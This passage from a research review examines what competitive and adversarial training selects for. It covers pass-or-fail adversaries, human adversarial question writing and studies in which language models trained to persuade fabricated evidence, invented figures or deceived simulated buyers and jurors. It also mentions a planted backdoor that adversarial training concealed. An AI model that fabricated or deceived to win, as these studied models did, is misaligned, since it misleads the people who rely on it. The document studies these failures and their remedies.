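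Larger pools weren't clearly better. Pools of four, six and eight models scored 87.5%, 88.0% and 86.5%, and these differences are again within the margin of error. Adding models to a pool doesn't necessarily add new kinds of challenge.

The study's main claim concerns the choice of instructions. Across 12 tests, the new method's average was up to 7.4% higher than that of Sparta Alignment, an earlier method that chooses instructions at random. However, the version with the 7.4% gain also used a different learning algorithm, GRPO. With Sparta's algorithm, the new method did 4.6% better in one pool, 1.3% better in the second and 0.5% worse in the third. The adaptive choice also had little time to make a difference. In the run the team examined closely, the program chose instructions almost uniformly for the first five of eight rounds, and by the end it chose the most frequent ones only about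 1.6 times as often as average.

The way ties are handled may have weakened it further. By the last round, the target gap is 15% of the scoring range, but a tie earns about 61% of the maximum reward for gap size. In the version that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, a tie provides no training data. Around 41% of the contests on MATH ended in ties.

### Questions written to fool a model

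People can also be the adversary. In adversarial data collection, workers try to write questions that a model gets wrong, and the model answers each one as they work. Developers then train a new model on those questions, hoping it will rely less on superficial patterns.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned workers to write either questions that fooled a model or ordinary questions, so differences between the workers couldn't explain the results. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets, but worse on ordinary questions from a varied collection of other sources.

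Wallace and colleagues suspected that such experiments had stopped too soon. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2022), they ran 20 rounds instead of the usual one to three, updating the model between rounds so that workers had to keep finding new weaknesses. The task was to judge whether a statement followed from a paragraph. Models trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on examples that workers wrote without trying to fool a model.

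The adversarial examples in this experiment were harder and more varied in wording and grammar, and they contained fewer accidental clues to the answer. Any of these differences could explain the gain. One round against one model may yield many examples of the same few weaknesses, whereas later rounds force workers to find new weaknesses once training has fixed the old ones. But Wallace and colleagues used only a small set of paragraphs, so their result doesn't overturn Kaushik's finding about tests from other sources. It suggests that many rounds can cover one narrow area well, but it doesn't show how many rounds it would take to cover a language.

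### Advice that carries over

The calculation with groups of eight holds for any training that compares pass-or-fail results, whether the adversary writes mazes, mathematics problems or prompt injections. A developer can therefore check for disengagement by counting the groups in which every result is the same. If most groups are like this, the adversary needs to change, or the training needs another source of reward, such as the points Bansal and colleagues gave their wrestlers for standing up.

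A target of 50% is much less general. It suits tasks that a developer can discard once the model has mastered them, but a model defending against attacks needs to succeed nearly every time. At the 0.05% failure rate that OpenAI reports for direct prompt injections, 99.6% of groups of eight attempts would contain no failure. The developer then has to find stronger or different attacks, or collect the rare failures and train on those, because it would make no sense to weaken the defender just to restore a 50% success rate.

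Restraint also belongs only in training, not in testing, since a real attacker has no reason to hold back.

Evidence from several sources, including Avida, Core War and the training of GPT-Red, supports variety in the adversary. How to obtain that variety depends more on the setting. Twenty rounds of human writing produced it in Wallace's experiment, but nine rounds against KataGo mostly produced new versions of one attack. There is no sign that Hahn's larger pools produced useful variety.

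Most of these experiments changed the adversary's strength and variety together, or changed the amount of training as well. Researchers would get a clearer answer by training four copies of the same model for the same time, one against each combination of strength (weak or strong) and variety (narrow or varied), and then testing all four against attacks not used in training.

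## What does competition select for when the score is not the goal?

Competition selects for whatever wins, which may not be what the developer wanted. A seller can win a customer with a better product or a more persuasive pitch, and the sale counts the same either way. Language models trained to win over simulated audiences have generally become more persuasive and often less truthful. Penalizing falsehoods reduces this problem, but in the best-measured case it also made the models less persuasive.

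### The best of a hundred

Suppose 100 contestants compete, and the judge's score is the sum of quality and persuasion, where persuasion means anything that sways the judge without improving the work. Both have an average of zero and follow a bell curve, with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_P$, and neither depends on the other. The highest of $n$ scores lies on average $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, and for 100 contestants $m_n$ is about 2.51. The winner's expected quality is then

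$$m_n\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_P^2}}$$

The table sets $\sigma_Q$ to 1. In the last row, persuasive contestants also tend to be worse ones, with a correlation of −0.5.

| Spread of persuasion | Winner's quality | Winner's persuasion | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | 0 | 2.51 |
| Same as quality | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.55 |
| Three times as large | 0.79 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
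| Three times as large, at the expense of quality | −0.47 | 7.1 | 6.6 |

When persuasion varies three times as much as quality, the winning score more than doubles, but the winner's quality falls by more than half. The winner is still better than the average contestant, and adding more contestants raises the winner's quality slightly, from 0.79 to 1.22 with 10,000 contestants.

In the last row, the winner is worse than average, and tougher competition lowers the winner's quality further, from −0.47 to −0.73 with 10,000 contestants. With this spread of persuasion, the winner is worse than average whenever the correlation between quality and persuasion is below −1/3. So an imperfect score causes a race to the bottom only when persuasion comes at the expense of quality, as it does when the most effective pitch is false.

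Adding judges helps only if their weaknesses differ. Averaging the scores of 20 judges with independent weaknesses would raise the winner's quality in the third row from 0.79 to 2.08, but it would stay at 0.79 if all 20 had the same weakness.

This problem arises even without training, when developers pick the highest-scoring of several answers a model has written. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that over-optimising an imperfect score causes trouble there and in two common methods of training on human preferences.

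### Customers, voters and readers

El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each text was based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article, and the prompts told the models to stay faithful to it. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them.

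In rejection fine-tuning, the model then learned to imitate the version that the majority preferred and the reasoning behind it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. The table shows the results of text feedback on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the same model before training, minus 50%. GPT-4o checked the sales texts for misrepresentation and the texts in the other two settings for figures that were not in the source.

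| Setting | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Qwen's social media posts are the clearest case. After training, the number with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. One post on a bombing put the death toll at 80, but the article had reported at least 78. Llama's posts, however, won more often after training and contained fewer invented figures.

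El and Zou's headline claim that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is much weaker than it sounds. The two numbers come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 points from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from text feedback. That rise amounts to three or four extra pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs the trained and untrained models both scored 2.54%. The headline claim about elections combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

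Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40%, although it barely sold more. Fine-tuning a model on its own pitches might therefore make it less accurate, regardless of which pitches the audience prefers. El and Zou could have tested this by training another copy on randomly chosen pitches.

The results also depend on who is in the audience. When El and Zou replaced the audience characters' biographies with short demographic profiles, the models still won more often after training. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populist language in elections by 19%. But the use of invented figures in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

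Simulated audiences lack some of the defences that real ones have. El and Zou's simulated customers had to buy one of two products and couldn't return one that didn't match its description. Some had the biographies of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. All 20 customers ran on the same model, so they may have shared weaknesses, which would make the extra judges useless.

Even so, the gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people. When 38 participants compared pitches from Llama before and after text feedback, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. The test covered only sales and didn't examine whether people preferred the false pitches in particular.

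The automated checks were narrow too. The disinformation check looked only for new numbers, so it would miss an invented quotation. People agreed with most of the labels, but they reviewed only 20 texts for each check.

### Is a rival necessary?

A model can learn to fabricate without a rival if its reward depends only on persuasion. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a simulated juror. Its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

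With a sceptical juror who started at 10%, the smaller model at first raised this probability by 49 percentage points, and by 86 after 100 training steps. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not practised.

These results are much stronger than El and Zou's, and the fixed list of evidence made fabrication easier to identify. Training with the sceptical juror also increased fabrication by the smaller model, which fabricated evidence in nearly every game, compared with 73% of games after training with a neutral juror.

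Across 8,800 games, logical argument, fabrication and misrepresentation were all associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward didn't depend on whether the persuasion was honest, so training could favour whichever kind was easier for the model.

Some of the fabrication was unintentional. As training went on, the models became worse at identifying fabricated claims as false. They also made more mistakes when answering as prosecutor than when asked outside the trial.

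Larger models show similar behaviour without any change to their parameters. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for contracts from a simulated client and then revised their own instructions once. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. Before the revision, all six models had deceived the client in at least 84% of sessions, so the revision increased behaviour that was already common.

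Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rival strategy can displace once it is common, but a single revision of the models' instructions can't test that. Models that revised with honesty in mind also won often, and Gemini won every contest. However, the success of Gemini and Kimi, two of the six models, isn't evidence that honesty can win. By the paper's count, they made more than five deceptive claims per session after revising this way, compared with about 3.7 for models that revised freely.

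*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that rivals matter. Its simulated merchants wrote listings for products from real catalogues. They fabricated very little when their products differed from their competitors', but much more when several merchants sold the same thing, because inventing features was then the only way to stand out. Six different instructions to be honest didn't solve the problem. When the merchants were also urged to win, 43% to 93% of the features they added had no basis in the product's record.

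How much a competitor gains by lying depends on the contest. Simulated buyers in that experiment nearly always chose a listing with several invented features over an honest one. *PieArena* (2026) analysed 3,270 negotiated deals between models and found that telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with only a 3.2-point larger share of the gains.

### Weeds and malaria parasites

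Some organisms have also evolved under selection by a judge who makes mistakes. A farmer who weeds by hand removes the weeds that are easiest to spot, so the ones that look most like the crop survive to produce seed. Barnyard grass in some rice fields closely resembles young rice, and in 2019 Ye and colleagues presented genetic evidence that human weeding selected for the resemblance.

Such plants face pressures besides hand weeding. *Weed genomics*, a review, mentions ploughing methods and herbicides. Two plants that share a flooded field might come to look alike partly because the same shape suits both.

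Diagnostic tests are a more recent source of selection on malaria parasites. In Africa, most rapid tests for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the species that causes most malaria deaths, detect a protein called HRP2, but some parasites have lost the gene for it. A patient infected with these parasites may test negative and go untreated, which gives the parasites more time to spread.

*Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* reports a survey of 12,572 people along the country's borders. It estimated that the tests would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases because the parasites lacked the gene for the protein the tests detect. One particular deletion of the gene had recently spread through every region in the survey, as we would expect if a rare mutation had become advantageous. The paper attributes the spread to the practice of treating only people who test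 positive.

However, testing can't be the whole explanation. Tanzania adopted HRP2 tests in 2009, but *Deletions of the Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes are common* (Kaaya, Kavishe and colleagues, 2022) found that only 1.6% of 122 samples from the north-east of the country lacked the HRP2 gene.

Another condition seems to be the earlier loss of HRP3, a similar protein that can also trigger the test. A parasite that has lost only HRP2 may still test positive, so it gains little. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* suggests that frequent HRP3 deletions in Ethiopia helped the HRP2 deletion to spread. But HRP3 was also missing from half of the Tanzanian samples, so its loss isn't enough on its own.

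In a mathematical model by Watson, Slater and colleagues (*Modelling the drivers of the spread of Plasmodium falciparum hrp2 gene deletions*, 2017), testing selected most strongly for the deletion where malaria was rare and many people sought treatment. This may be because people in places where malaria is common often carry several strains at once, and a single strain without the deletion is enough to turn the test positive.

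A fall in positive tests can therefore mean that there is less malaria or that the test now misses more of it. Developers of AI systems face a similar ambiguity. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, adversarial training did not remove a fault deliberately planted in a language model, but made it harder to detect.

### Narrowing the gap

The problem doesn't arise when winning is the goal. A chess program that checkmates its opponent has done what its developers wanted, and persuasion can't make a faulty sorting network sort a list. Developers can make other tasks more like these by rewarding results they can check, as OpenAI does when it rewards its defenders for finishing the user's task.

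If a judge decides the result, a better judge should help. In the calculation above, a judge who was only a third as easily swayed would raise the winner's quality from 0.79 to 1.77. But a judge that does better on a fixed test isn't always better to train against. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes AI judges that scored higher on validation tests when they reasoned before answering. The advantage shrank, and often reversed, once another model was trained to get high scores from them.

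Wei and colleagues tried penalising the prosecutor directly. An automated auditor looked for 11 kinds of misconduct, such as fabrication, threats and impersonating an authority, and each kind it found reduced the model's reward by 0.3 points. The prompt also explained which strategies were acceptable. Some of the models had first learned from honest examples written by GPT-5.4 mini. The table shows the changes after 200 training steps.

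| Training | Model size | Kinds of misconduct per game | Change in juror's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 4 billion parameters | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Penalty | 8 billion | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Honest examples, then penalty | 4 billion | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Honest examples, then penalty | 8 billion | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The models became both more persuasive and better behaved, so the trade-off is not absolute. But they gained much less persuasiveness than they had from training without penalties and with a simpler prompt. That training had increased the smaller model's effect on the juror by 76% and more than doubled the larger model's.

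Most of the improvement came from less coercion. Distortion of the facts was harder to reduce, which may be partly because the penalty counted kinds of misconduct rather than individual lies. A prosecutor who fabricated six pieces of evidence lost the same 0.3 points as one who fabricated a single piece. The same model served as juror, as auditor during training and as auditor in the final test, so some of the measured improvement could reflect its blind spots.

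Among the gentler remedies, explaining the rules and training on honest examples reduced misconduct at first, but much of the benefit disappeared once the model trained on persuasion alone. Teaching the model to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at that task, but it used misaligned strategies about as often as before.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents whose employer would benefit from a lie. One deception rate fell from 21% to 17% or 18% after training aimed at honesty, depending on the method, but the margin of error was about 16 points either way, so the training's effect is uncertain.

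Checking what a model writes may not be enough. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes bargaining agents that used bland language while making offers the other side should not have accepted.

An online marketplace usually can't check every claim, so Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that relies on customer complaints. If $D$ is the share of a merchant's customers who complain and $r$ is its reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, the merchant loses reputation by

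$$c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\,D-\tau)$$

where $c$ sets the overall severity. The allowance $\tau$ protects honest merchants, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. In the simulation these were 5% of customers and the allowance was 7.5%, so an honest merchant kept all its sales. A flat penalty without an allowance would have cost it 9% of them. The factor $1+\lambda r$ makes the penalty up to 4.6 times as heavy for trusted merchants, whose customers are less likely to notice a false claim.

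The penalty protected customers by reducing the sales of merchants that lied, but it hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when a note, sent after their reputation fell, told them to reconsider their behavior. When they also remembered this lesson in later rounds, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. The note didn't mention honesty, and notes on other topics sent at similar times had almost no effect.

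Yang and colleagues didn't train the merchants on their sales, so it is unknown whether the improvement would survive the kind of pressure that undid Wei's honest examples. The scheme also fails if misled customers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, which could easily happen when buyers can't find out that a claim was false.
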